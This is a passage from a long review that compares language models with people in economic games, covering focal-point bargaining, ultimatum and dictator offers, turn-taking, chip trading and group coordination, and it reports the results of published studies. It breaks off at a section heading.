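In the Bargaining Table, the discs have positions, so players can divide them by nearness. Players can't use that rule in Schelling's division of $100, where the obvious choice is an even split, and 90% of his respondents claimed half.

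Researchers have given language models similar games, but no study directly comparing their claims with people's has been found. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models divide 100 tokens under Schelling's rules. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes a version with one dollar, repeated over five rounds.

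In a sample game from the dollar experiment, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium writes that demanding the whole dollar would be risky and demands 40 cents. The other player demands 50, so both get their amounts and 10 cents are left unclaimed. In a later round, Phi-3 demands 45 cents and the other player 75, and both get nothing. One game can't establish what the model usually does. Also, only the opening round resembles Schelling's question, because after that each player has seen what the other demanded.

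*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) is one source of data on how people bargain with models, with 1,788 human decisions. But the players in that game take turns and respond to visible offers, so even an equal split would not be evidence of tacit coordination.

A comparison of simultaneous claims would also need a different measure from the cross-group index, because two claims can be compatible without being the same. Against Schelling's respondents, a model that always claimed $50 or always claimed $40 would reach an agreement at least 90% of the time, although claiming $40 would earn it less and leave money unclaimed. A model that always claimed $60 would fail at least 90% of the time. An average claim near $50 could hide a mixture of $40 and $60 claims, so the comparison would need the full distribution.

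Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's experiment with aces would be a harder test, because players could divide the £10 evenly or in proportion to the aces they held. Isoni and colleagues report that 33% of the players with one of the four aces demanded £2.50, but only 12% of those with three demanded £7.50. Another 24% of the players with three aces demanded £6, between the even split and £7.50. Giving models the same cards would show whether they compromise in the same way, and whether they too follow the aces less often when that would give them the larger share.

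## Splitting money in the ultimatum and dictator games

Researchers have rarely asked language models to divide money by simultaneous claims, but they have often had them play the ultimatum and dictator games. People often split the money evenly in these games, which makes them useful here even though neither tests tacit coordination. A model might do the same because half stands out, because its training favoured fairness, or because its training data described the experiments.

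### What people offer and refuse

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses human averages from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. In the ultimatum game, proposers offer 40% of the money on average, and responders refuse 16% of offers. In the dictator game, dictators give away 28% on average.

Refusals depend heavily on the offer. Sreedhar and Chilton report in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning* that responders refuse an offer of a tenth of the money about 90% of the time. Equal splits are often the most common ultimatum offer, but they must be less dominant among dictators. If dictators give 28% on average, at most 56% of them can have given exactly half, even if all the others gave nothing.

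A dictator's gift can't be refused, so it reflects only the dictator's own preferences, which may include a wish to follow a norm. An ultimatum offer also reflects the proposer's belief about what the responder will refuse. If responders refuse $10 out of $100 nine times in ten but almost always accept $50, a proposer earns $9 on average by offering $10 and nearly $50 by offering $50. Even a completely selfish proposer should therefore offer far more than the minimum. The gap between dictator gifts of 28% and ultimatum offers of 40% suggests that people's ultimatum offers combine some generosity with some caution.

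Most of the experiments behind these averages took place at universities in Europe, North America and Israel, but Bin Tareaf notes that offers and refusals vary substantially between cultures.

### Do models offer more when the other player can refuse?

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models play both games. They copied the ultimatum instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India and adapted them for the dictator game. The stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with the top stake ten times the highest in the original experiment. The prompt stated that the model already had either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in every condition.

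The villagers offered only 19% on average, less than half the usual 40%. This may be because their instructions included the argument that a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most. The villagers' 19% is therefore the right comparison for these models.

The table shows average shares over the four stakes that the villagers also faced.

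| | Given as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| *Villagers* | *not tried* | *19%* |

(The article's list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 where its text has GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.)

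The first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, as people usually do, while the other five offered less. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to distinguish between the games, but the instructions may instead explain the lower offers. Both versions recommend the lowest offer, but only the ultimatum version explains at length why the responder should accept it. A model that follows the advice in its prompt might therefore offer less in the ultimatum game, even if it understands that the responder can refuse. Sonnet 4.5 also may not belong in this group, since at 2,000 rupees it offered 40% in the ultimatum game and only 20% in the dictator game.

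Opus 4.1's average offer was almost the same as the villagers', but it responded to the stakes very differently. The villagers' offers fell steadily from 24% at 20 rupees to 12% at 20,000. Over the same four stakes, Opus offered 23%, 37%, 8% and 14%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that offered a smaller share each time the stake rose, and its offers were tiny throughout. GPT-5.1's average offer never fell below 41%.

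Initial wealth had no significant effect on the villagers' offers, but it lowered the offers of nine of the ten models, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and by 1 to 9 points for the other seven. Perhaps those models treated the 493 rupees as a hint about how to play. Already having money could equally make a person more generous.

Polachek and colleagues also tested a prompt meant to produce more human-like decisions. The original prompt began by telling the model to respond as if it were human, and the new version repeated this just before asking for the offer. The repetition raised Kimi's offers by 30 percentage points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15, and lowered Sonnet's by 7. It hardly affected GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

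Opus's average offer rose to about 40%. That is typical of people in most ultimatum experiments, but people who read these instructions offered only half as much. The prompt may have led Opus to the textbook figure rather than to a better prediction of how people would respond to these instructions.

### Offers that depend on who is playing

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, studied only the ultimatum game. They varied whether the model decided for itself or advised a human user, whether the other player was a person or another AI model, and whether the sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. They ran each combination 50 times with each of six models, without naming the game, and asked for a reason with each decision. In a separate set of prompts, the model was the responder and stated the smallest share it would accept.

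| | Average offer | Change in offer when the stake rises tenfold (percentage points) | Average minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear change | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of play. In "Spock mode", named after the logical *Star Trek* character, a model makes and accepts very low offers, as standard theory recommends for selfish players. In "human mode", it makes roughly equal offers and refuses low ones. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half, which few people would do.

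The same model can favor different splits in different situations. DeepSeek's average offer of 33% combines four patterns, according to a regression that accounts for 94% of the variation in its offers. When DeepSeek played for itself against a person, it offered about 50% at every stake. When it advised a person, it recommended offering slightly less than half to another person but only about 10% to an AI model. When it played for itself against another AI model, its offer fell from about 54% at $10 to 6% at $10,000. A researcher who tested only the first situation might have concluded that DeepSeek prefers equal splits in general.

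Llama 3.3 70B changed even more. It gave away more than 90% when playing for itself against another AI model, but recommended giving away less than 10% when advising a person in the same position.

Some of the extreme generosity could come from the answer format. In the prompt, the model has $10 "to distribute" between itself and the other player, and the answer form has one field for the amount to keep and another for the amount to "distribute". A model that took the second field to mean the whole sum being divided would enter $10 there and $0 in the first, appearing to give everything away. But this would not easily explain why Llama's offers fell sharply when it advised a person, because that prompt uses the same word. It also doesn't fit a response from Mistral that advised the user to keep $1 and offer the other $9 to make sure the AI accepted.

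Mistral's explanation also suggests that "altruistic" may not be the right word. The stated reason for many of the generous models' offers was the risk of refusal, and a selfish proposer who badly overestimated that risk would make large offers too. A dictator game would distinguish altruism from this kind of selfishness, since a model that gives away 90% only to avoid refusal should give much less when nobody can refuse. Araujo and Uhlig did not run one. They also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer.

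If these offers were predictions of what another model would accept, they were often inaccurate. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than 90% of the money, but as a responder to another AI model it would have accepted a little over a quarter on average. DeepSeek advised a person facing an AI model to offer only 10%, which was less than DeepSeek itself would accept as the responder. A user who followed this advice against another copy of DeepSeek would have earned nothing.

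GPT-5 mini's low offers suit a responder who accepts almost anything, as GPT-5 mini does but people do not. When GPT-5 mini advised a person on how much to offer another person, it recommended only about 4% on average. This advice is rational only if the other person is selfish and expects nothing more. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people refuse anything below 25%, and estimate that the advice would cost the user about 92% of what a better offer could earn.

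Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the generous offers come from training models to be helpful and polite. They did not test this, which would require comparing the same models before and after that training.

### Matching the average without matching people

Average offers can hide differences between how people and models choose. If half the proposers in a population offer $50 out of $100 and the other half offer $30, the average offer is $40. A model that always offers $40 matches this average, although nobody in the population makes that offer. A model that always offers $50 misses the average by $10 but makes the same offer as half the population.

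Researchers often compare whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount that one group's answers would have to shift to match the other group's. In this example, the distance is $10 for both models, so the first model is no closer than the second to the population's distribution, even though it matches the average.

Bin Tareaf tested twelve small, downloadable models. Only Qwen2.5-14B had an average ultimatum offer close enough to the human average of 40% to pass his test, and it seems to have offered 40% almost every time. Seven others averaged between 47 and 51%, and the other four offered about 20% or 60%. None of the twelve matched the average human gift in the dictator game.

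*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the distributions of choices made by 20 models, including several released in 2026, with those of people. The human data came from MobLab, a platform on which people in more than 50 countries have played economic games. For each game, the comparison used 200 human choices and each model's answers to the same instructions. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept out of $100. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions, in dollars, for five of the models.

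| | Dictator | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 25.8 | 8.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.8 | 11.1 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Centaur-70B | 26.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

All nine closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored exactly 25.8 in the dictator game, which suggests that they all gave the same amount every time. That amount was probably $50, but a model that always gave nothing would also score 25.8 if the average human gift was $25.80, which is plausible. In either case, the models' answers varied less than people's.

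GPT 4.1, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also have the same responder score, 32.4. They may all have accepted almost any offer, which would give this score if people demanded about a third of the money on average. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, was much closer to people in both ultimatum roles but no closer as a dictator.

Model choices also vary less than people's in dictator games with only two options. *General Social Agents* (2025) repeats six such games in which the dictator chooses between two fixed ways of splitting money, called "Left" and "Right". In five of them, people's choices were divided fairly evenly between the two options. The untrained baseline model chose "Right" almost every time in nearly all the games. Swapping the labels would help show whether the model was responding to the payoffs or to the word "Right".

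A lack of variety does not show that a model misunderstands people. As with the word lists, these comparisons are between one model's repeated answers and single answers from many people. BehaviorBench also described the model as a player in an economics game and asked for its own choice, without asking it to imitate people.

When Huang and colleagues instead asked the models to describe how a population would choose, most did far better. Across all nine game roles in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average distance fell from 21.3 to 5.4 and GPT 5.6 Sol's from 24.9 to 6.5. A fresh sample of people would score about 2.0. These models can describe fairly well how people's choices vary, but their own choices do not follow that pattern.

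Giving the models information about individual people also helped them predict the group's overall choices, but it did little to help them predict each person's choice. Huang and colleagues showed the models what a person had chosen in other games and asked for that person's choice as dictator. Gemini's distance fell from 25.8 to 5.2, so it predicted about the right mixture of generous and selfish dictators. But its average error for each person was still $23.80. Judging by the earlier score of 25.8, a model that gave the same answer for everyone would have done nearly as well.

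### Why a model might choose half

A model that always gives half may be following a norm that people endorse more often than they follow it themselves. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports how appropriate people found different gifts out of 10. Ratings rose up to a gift of 5 and fell at 6, and 5 was rated highest whether the dictator was a person or a language model. A model trained to act in ways people approve of could easily learn to give half, even though human dictators give 28% on average.

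Changing how much a gift is worth to the recipient can test whether a model favors equal earnings. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game in which the recipient gets $4 for every dollar the dictator gives up from $100. A dictator who wants equal earnings should give up only $20, which leaves both players with $80. An altruistic dictator might give up much more, because the recipient gains four times what the dictator loses. A dictator who chooses $50 just because it is half will still choose $50, leaving the recipient with $200 and the dictator with $50.

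In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) varied the value of gifts in this way with two OpenAI models. In an earlier study, researchers had found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended to give away half in the ordinary dictator game and had taken this as a sign of fairness. Dodivers and Rafai concluded instead that half was a focal point for ChatGPT-3.5. The choices of the more advanced GPT-4o fitted altruism better than a dislike of inequality.

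"Focal point" has a weaker meaning here than in a coordination game. A dictator has nobody to match, so the result shows at most that half stands out to the model, not that the model predicts anyone else will choose half. ChatGPT-3.5 may also have given too little weight to the changed value of a gift, which would produce the same result.

Schelling's puzzle with two piles of money would be a better test because it removes fairness and altruism as motives and gives the player a partner to match. To rule out a habit of halving, one could also ask the model to divide the money without a partner and check whether even splits are more common when it has to match someone.

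### Recall of a famous experiment

Language models contain knowledge about the ultimatum game. Sreedhar and Chilton found that even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could work out its rules from the name alone. Polachek and colleagues print two examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had 20 rupees to divide. In both, it recalled that proposers often offer 30 to 40% and that people often reject offers below 20%. In the first example, it settled on offering 5 rupees.

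But DeepSeek-R1 did not repeat the results of the experiments it recalled. Its most common offer was one rupee, and its offers averaged only 4%. In the second example, it went back and forth between the offers people usually make and the minimum, which the instructions advised. It may have used its knowledge of past experiments as one consideration among several, as an economics student would.

Araujo and Uhlig considered a "parrot mode", in which models merely copy published results, and concluded from the models' stated reasons that it played little or no role. This is weak evidence, given their own warning about those reasons. The models' offers also changed with the stakes and players, which would not happen if they copied a single famous figure. But a model could have learned to vary its offers with the stakes, because published experiments also report that people offer smaller shares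 when the stakes are high.

Bin Tareaf tested recall more directly by changing the payoffs so that the usual human behaviour no longer made sense. In his altered ultimatum game, a responder who refused got 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. A responder who wanted the most points should refuse any offer below 40, including offers of 33 or 37 that people would often accept in the ordinary game. He presented the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, in both versions, so the results did not depend on what the models offered each other.

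Only one of the twelve models set the right threshold for accepting offers in the altered game, where a player who refused got 40 points. R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model and the only one in the group trained for reasoning, refused offers from 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted those of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction and three did not move them. Another three showed no clear threshold in the altered game. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, even offers of 10 points in the altered one.

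The last model, Qwen3-32B, is the most likely to have recalled the human threshold. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the altered one it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, although refusing those two would have paid more. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised boundary, because the conventional human threshold for refusing is around a third of the money. The pattern suggests recall, but the model might instead have adjusted to refusal being more attractive, and adjusted too little. If it had memorised the human threshold, it would probably have used that threshold in the ordinary game too.

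Bin Tareaf also disguised the games with different cover stories and action labels, and separately asked the models whether they recognised the experiment from its instructions. Whether a model could name the experiment did not predict how it behaved. This is evidence against the simplest recall explanation, in which a model identifies the game and then gives the famous answer. Recall could still play a part, since a model could have learned to offer half from many descriptions of the game without being able to name it.

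All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The largest models were not tested, and they might respond to altered payoffs as R1-Distill did. If so, their even splits in the ordinary game would be harder to explain as recall, but those splits could still come from either a preference for fairness or a belief about what the responder will refuse.

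## People and language models playing each other

Most comparisons so far use choices that people and models made separately. Aharon and colleagues, for example, scored models against answers that students had already given, so neither side could adjust to the other. A few experimenters have had people and models play each other, but a person may choose differently on learning that the partner is a machine.

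### Taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) gave five models a version of this game in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. If both players go to football, the football fan earns 10 points and the ballet fan earns 7. The payoffs are reversed if both go to ballet, and neither player earns anything if they go separately. Schelling's version of heads or tails with unequal prizes had the same structure.

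If the couple plays only once, one of them has to settle for the smaller prize. Over ten rounds they can take turns, which gives each 85 points. People often settle into this pattern, partly because it wastes nothing and favours nobody. The same is true of all 252 ways to divide ten rounds into five of football and five of ballet, but strict alternation is easier to recognise than nearly all the others, and a player can propose it silently by giving way every second round.

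Akata and colleagues wrote a simple program that alternates between its partner's favourite option and its own, starting with its partner's. They paired it with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds. It did the same when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order, or replaced the points with dollars or coins.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 during the game to predict the program's next move, its predictions were right from round 5 onwards. When they asked it to predict the same moves in the role of an outside observer, its predictions were right from round 3. But GPT-4 didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves.

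The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before making its own, and GPT-4 started alternating in round 5. The table shows the effect on points, calculated from the published rates.

| GPT-4's play against the alternating program | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points | Program's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses its favourite | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Predicts first, then chooses | 8 | 71 | 65 |
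| Takes turns throughout (hypothetical) | 10 | 85 | 85 |

GPT-4's failure to alternate therefore lowered its own score as well as its partner's. Predicting the other player's choice before making its own didn't always lead to turn-taking, though. When two copies of GPT-4 both did this, they predicted each other's choices well and matched in all ten rounds, but always on the first player's favourite.

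Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds each against GPT-4. The model either played as usual or was instructed to predict the participant's move before choosing its own. Participants matched the predicting version's choices more often, scored more points with it, and were more likely to think it was human.

This is good evidence that a model coordinates better with people when it predicts their choices before making its own. It doesn't show whether people treat a machine differently, because all the participants were told that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, and none played a person. GPT-4 is also an old model, and in the ordinary version it had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models that reason before answering might predict the other player's choice unprompted.

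### Bargaining over shrinking points

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, did tell people what kind of partner they had. Each of the 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained ten times over how to divide 100 points, with a new partner every time. The first player makes an offer, which the second player can accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first player can then accept the counteroffer or make one last offer. If the second player refuses the last offer, both get nothing.

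After one refusal, the first player's points are worth 60% of their original value and the second player's only 40%. After two, they are worth 36% and 16%. If both players cared only about points, the first player could keep everything at the last stage. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 points at the middle stage and could keep only 40, worth 16 after the discount. So the first player would need to offer only about 16 points at the start, but hardly anyone offered so little.

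A third of the participants bargained with each other and a third with GPT-5.4. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but half the time the experimenters paid a participant what an AI player had earned against somebody else, so points left to the AI could go to another person.

| | Person with person | Person with AI | Person with AI, whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average first offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
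| People's first offers of exactly 50, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| First offers that people accepted | 88.5% | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| Bargains settled at the first offer | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Bargains that ended with nothing for either side | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People played differently with the AI only as proposers. They offered it 3.5 points less than they offered a person and were much less likely to propose an equal split. As responders, they accepted offers below 50 about equally often from a person (85.3%) and from the AI (86.0%). They were more willing to accept such offers when refusing could cost another person money.

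The lower offers have at least two possible explanations. People may care less about a machine's earnings, or they may expect a machine to accept less. If the first were the only explanation, offers should have risen when the AI's points could go to a person, and they didn't. But that test is weak, because the instructions didn't spell out that the AI's points could go to somebody else, and many participants reported that the rule had little effect on their decisions.

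The second explanation is hard to check because Fu and colleagues asked participants beforehand what the AI would offer, but not what it would accept. Participants predicted similar offers from the AI and from people. They expected the AI to offer more than the 40 points it almost always offered.

The lower offers, which averaged 38.2 points, were close to the best available against GPT-5.4. In separate runs, the model accepted 62% of offers of 30 points, 84% of offers of 34 and 98% of offers of 38. When it refused, it usually offered the person 60 points, by then worth 36. A first player who would accept that counteroffer could expect to earn about 57 points by offering 30, 61 by offering 34 and slightly more by offering 38, compared with 50 from an equal split. Experience may have helped, since people's offers fell by almost a point per round in all three groups.

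Each responder saw the offer before deciding, as in the ultimatum game, so this wasn't tacit coordination. The results still show that people adjust to a machine partner, though the adjustment can be small.

### The same trading game in separate groups

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested people and models under identical conditions but never had them play each other. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and $1. Someone who valued blue chips at 20 cents could therefore sell them to someone who valued them at 90 cents, and both would gain. Each player made three proposals, which the other two could accept or refuse.

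The researchers then replayed the same games with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and "Bayesian agents", which are programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and refuse, then propose the trade that should earn them the most. The table shows the results for the version with three colours. The middle column gives the group's total gain as a share of the maximum possible.

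| | Share of possible gains | Chips offered per chip requested (median of accepted trades) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.5 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.9 |

People and GPT-4o gained about the same amount in different ways. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o offered more chips than it asked for, and the other copies readily accepted. Qian and colleagues attribute people's one-for-one trades to a norm of fairness. Equal numbers are also easier to recognize than equal values, because everyone can see how many chips change hands but nobody knows what they are worth to the others. One for one may have been an obvious rate for the same reason that nearness was an obvious rule on the Bargaining Table.

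Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, came closer to the human rate. About 90% of their proposals traded one chip for one chip. But they gained much less than people did, because trading one chip at a time misses most of the possible gain.

People and models never traded with each other in the experiment, so it can't show how people would treat a model. Qian and colleagues suspect that people who realised a trader was this generous might demand more. If so, the one-for-one rate observed among people would be a poor guide to what they would propose to GPT-4o.

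In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) also tested models in experiments designed for people, using rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. The models followed some human rules of thumb, such as switching moves depending on the last result, but applied them more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game. GPT-4 had a similar problem with the alternating program. A player who follows a fixed rule, even one that people use, has more trouble matching a partner who adjusts during the game.

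### What people expect a model to choose

To match a model, a person has to predict its choice, and people's predictions can be badly wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two thirds of the average won £3. A player who expects the others to average 50 has a reason to guess lower. But the others can work this out too, which is a reason to go lower still, and the reasoning ends at zero.

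The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the eleven who chose zero against the models, six said a model could reason its way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone could share the prize.

Both models actually chose 50. The students' mistake did not hurt them, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. A student who chose 0 faced a target of about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. In a coordination game, the same mistake would have lost them the prize.

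Some of the drop from 29 to 23 may reflect practice, since the students always played the models last. In one session, students played the human version of this game first, before they had any practice. Without that session, the difference shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and a newer model might well choose a number near zero.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* is more relevant to the question because it includes a pure coordination game. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose one of Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Saturn. Partners earned 5 units each if they chose the same planet and 2 each if they didn't. Nearly 2,000 participants chose twice, once for when their partner chose and once for when an early version of ChatGPT chose on the partner's behalf.

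When paired with another person, 69% of people chose the most common planet, compared with 60% when paired with ChatGPT. ChatGPT rarely chose that planet, so pairs that included it earned significantly less. People who still chose the popular planet usually failed to match ChatGPT, and those who chose another had to guess which of the other four it would name.

Another result suggests that they would have guessed badly. Dvorak and colleagues showed separate raters pairs of decisions, one from a person and one from ChatGPT, and paid them for identifying ChatGPT's. When the decision was which planet to name, the raters were right less than half the time. This is worse than chance, so their expectations of ChatGPT misled them. They may have expected it to name the obvious planet.

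Participants who didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT chose much as they did with a person. Telling participants that their partner was a machine therefore seems to have caused the change.

### When both players try to adapt

If people and a model usually give different answers, a person and the model can fail to match because each switches to the other's usual answer, like an American and a Briton who each choose the other country's word. The table shows all four outcomes.

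| | Model keeps its own answer | Model switches to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Person keeps their own answer** | No match | Match |
| **Person switches to the model's answer** | Match | No match |

Exactly one of them has to switch. This is what happened between the two copies of GPT-4 that always met at the first player's favourite. If the person switches with probability *a* and the model with probability *b*, and they decide independently, the chance of a match is

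*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

If the person and the model each switch half the time, they match half the time. If the model always switches and only one person in ten does, they match 90% of the time. In a repeated game, unlike a single round, the players can see a mismatch and correct it, though GPT-4 failed to do so without help.

The planet results suggest that the model should adapt to people, because most people hardly changed their choices when they played it. If ChatGPT had always named the planet people chose most often, it would have matched 60% of the people who knew they were playing it. Two people playing each other would have matched between 50% and 57% of the time, depending on how the 31% of choices that weren't the most common planet were spread over the remaining four. A model that always gave the most common human answer could therefore have been a better partner than another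 person, even though some people chose differently because they were playing a machine.

That calculation assumes that people would keep choosing as they did. If they learned that models tend to give unusual answers, more of them might switch away from the usual human answer, and a model aiming for that answer would then match them less often. Telling people in advance that the model will aim for the usual human answer could prevent this, because anyone who believed it could choose as if they were playing with another person.

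## Whether results from one-shot games carry over to other tasks

A model that finds the right focal point in a one-shot game might be good at working with others in general, or only at that kind of game. Researchers have tested models on tasks less like Schelling's puzzles, such as predicting where a missing hiker went or sharing forks at a table. In some of these tasks the players have to make different choices, so picking the most obvious option, as they would in heads or tails, can make them fail.

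### Searching for missing hikers

Aharon and colleagues gave a model maps from 65 real cases in which a hiker had gone missing. Each map was centred on the hiker's last known position or the place where the search began, and showed features such as trails, roads, streams and slopes. The model marked the one point where it thought the hiker was most likely to be, and the researchers measured how far that point was from where the hiker was found. They compared a plain prompt with four others that drew attention to how people move and which parts of the terrain stand out.

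Over all 65 cases, the best of the four prompts reduced the mean error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 judged "focal", meaning that the hiker was found near a salient feature such as a trail junction or a lake, the mean error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. The prompt must therefore have increased the error in the other 29 cases by about 186 metres on average.

A search team couldn't have used this result, because GPT-5.5 sorted the cases after seeing where each hiker was found. When given the map without that location, it classified all 65 cases as having enough salient features to guide a search. The result is also partly circular, since advice to look near salient features tends to help when the hiker was near one.

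Which cases count as focal also depends on the model judging them. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted only 19, and in those the same prompt reduced the error from 3,086 to 2,882 metres. Both gains are statistically significant on their own, but the researchers had tried four prompts. Multiplying the p-values by four, a strict correction for this, would leave the gain significant in GPT-5.5's cases (p of about 0.02) but not in Gemini's (p of about 0.10).

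The researchers chose each map's width, from 8 to 20 kilometres, so that the map would include the place where the hiker was found. This narrowed down where the hiker could be. It doesn't favour one prompt over another, but the errors might be larger in a real search, where nobody knows how big the map needs to be.

The data include the hikers' locations but no human guesses to compare with the model's. The task also resembles the guess task more than the coordinate task. The model tried to predict where a person had gone, and the data don't show whether that person was trying to go where searchers would look.

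### Adjusting numbers as a group

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compare people and models in a game for 2 to 17 players. In each of up to 15 rounds, every player submits a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players never see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn whether their total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much.

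The human data come from 18 groups in a 2011 experiment by Roberts and Goldstone. The models played in groups of the same sizes with the same targets. The table shows the share of games solved when the players learned the size of their error and the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 72% | 45% |
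| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 12% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 4% | 5% |

The DeepSeek models did about as well as people except in the largest groups, while Gemini and Llama did much worse. Feedback on the size of the error clearly helped people but often made the models do worse. Llama solved 76% of the games with 4 to 7 players when told only whether the total was too high or too low, but 4% when also told by how much.

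One reason is that the models tended to overcorrect. On average, groups of people changed their total by about 77% of the last error, and groups of models by about 139%. If the total was 40 too low, a typical human group would add about 31 and still be 9 short, while a typical model group would add about 55 and overshoot by 15.

The models also changed their numbers far more often than people did. People increasingly kept their numbers as the total approached the target, especially in the larger groups. Some people never changed their number during a game (4% of players in small groups, 12% in medium ones and 19% in large ones). No model player did this, and in many groups nearly all the models changed their numbers every round.

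Suppose two players' total is 1 short of the target. If both add 1, the total is 1 over, and if both then subtract 1, it is 1 short again. To hit the target, one player has to change their number while the other keeps theirs the same. When small groups of DeepSeek-V3 played without step-by-step reasoning, they failed in 30% of the games in which they knew the size of the error, but their final total in those games was only 1.2 away from the target on average.

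Staying put becomes more important as the group grows. Suppose that *n* players are 1 short and each adds 1 with probability *q*, independently of the others. They reach the target if exactly one of them moves, which has probability

*nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of success is highest when *q* is 1/*n*. Two players should each move half the time, which gives them a 50% chance. Seventeen players should each move about 6% of the time, and even then their chance is 38%. If everyone always moves, the chance is zero.

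In this game, two players can both choose an obvious number and still miss the target. In one two-player session, DeepSeek-V3.1 noted that it had opened all nine earlier games with 25. It calculated that about 38 would be a better opening, then chose 25 again because it was "a common starting point". All the targets were between 51 and 100, so two players who both open with 25 are certain to miss.

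People solved the games faster with practice, by between half a round and one round per game on average, while most of the models hardly improved. Maini and colleagues also advised small groups of models to develop a consistent role different from the other players', but the games took longer with this advice in five of the six comparisons. Combining different models in one group didn't help either.

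The researchers retrained a small Qwen model by rewarding it for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason, and its chance of doing so rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Groups often did best with versions from midway through training, which sometimes switched and sometimes kept their number. This is better evidence that constant switching harms a group than the comparison with people, because people differ from models in many other ways.

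### Sharing forks

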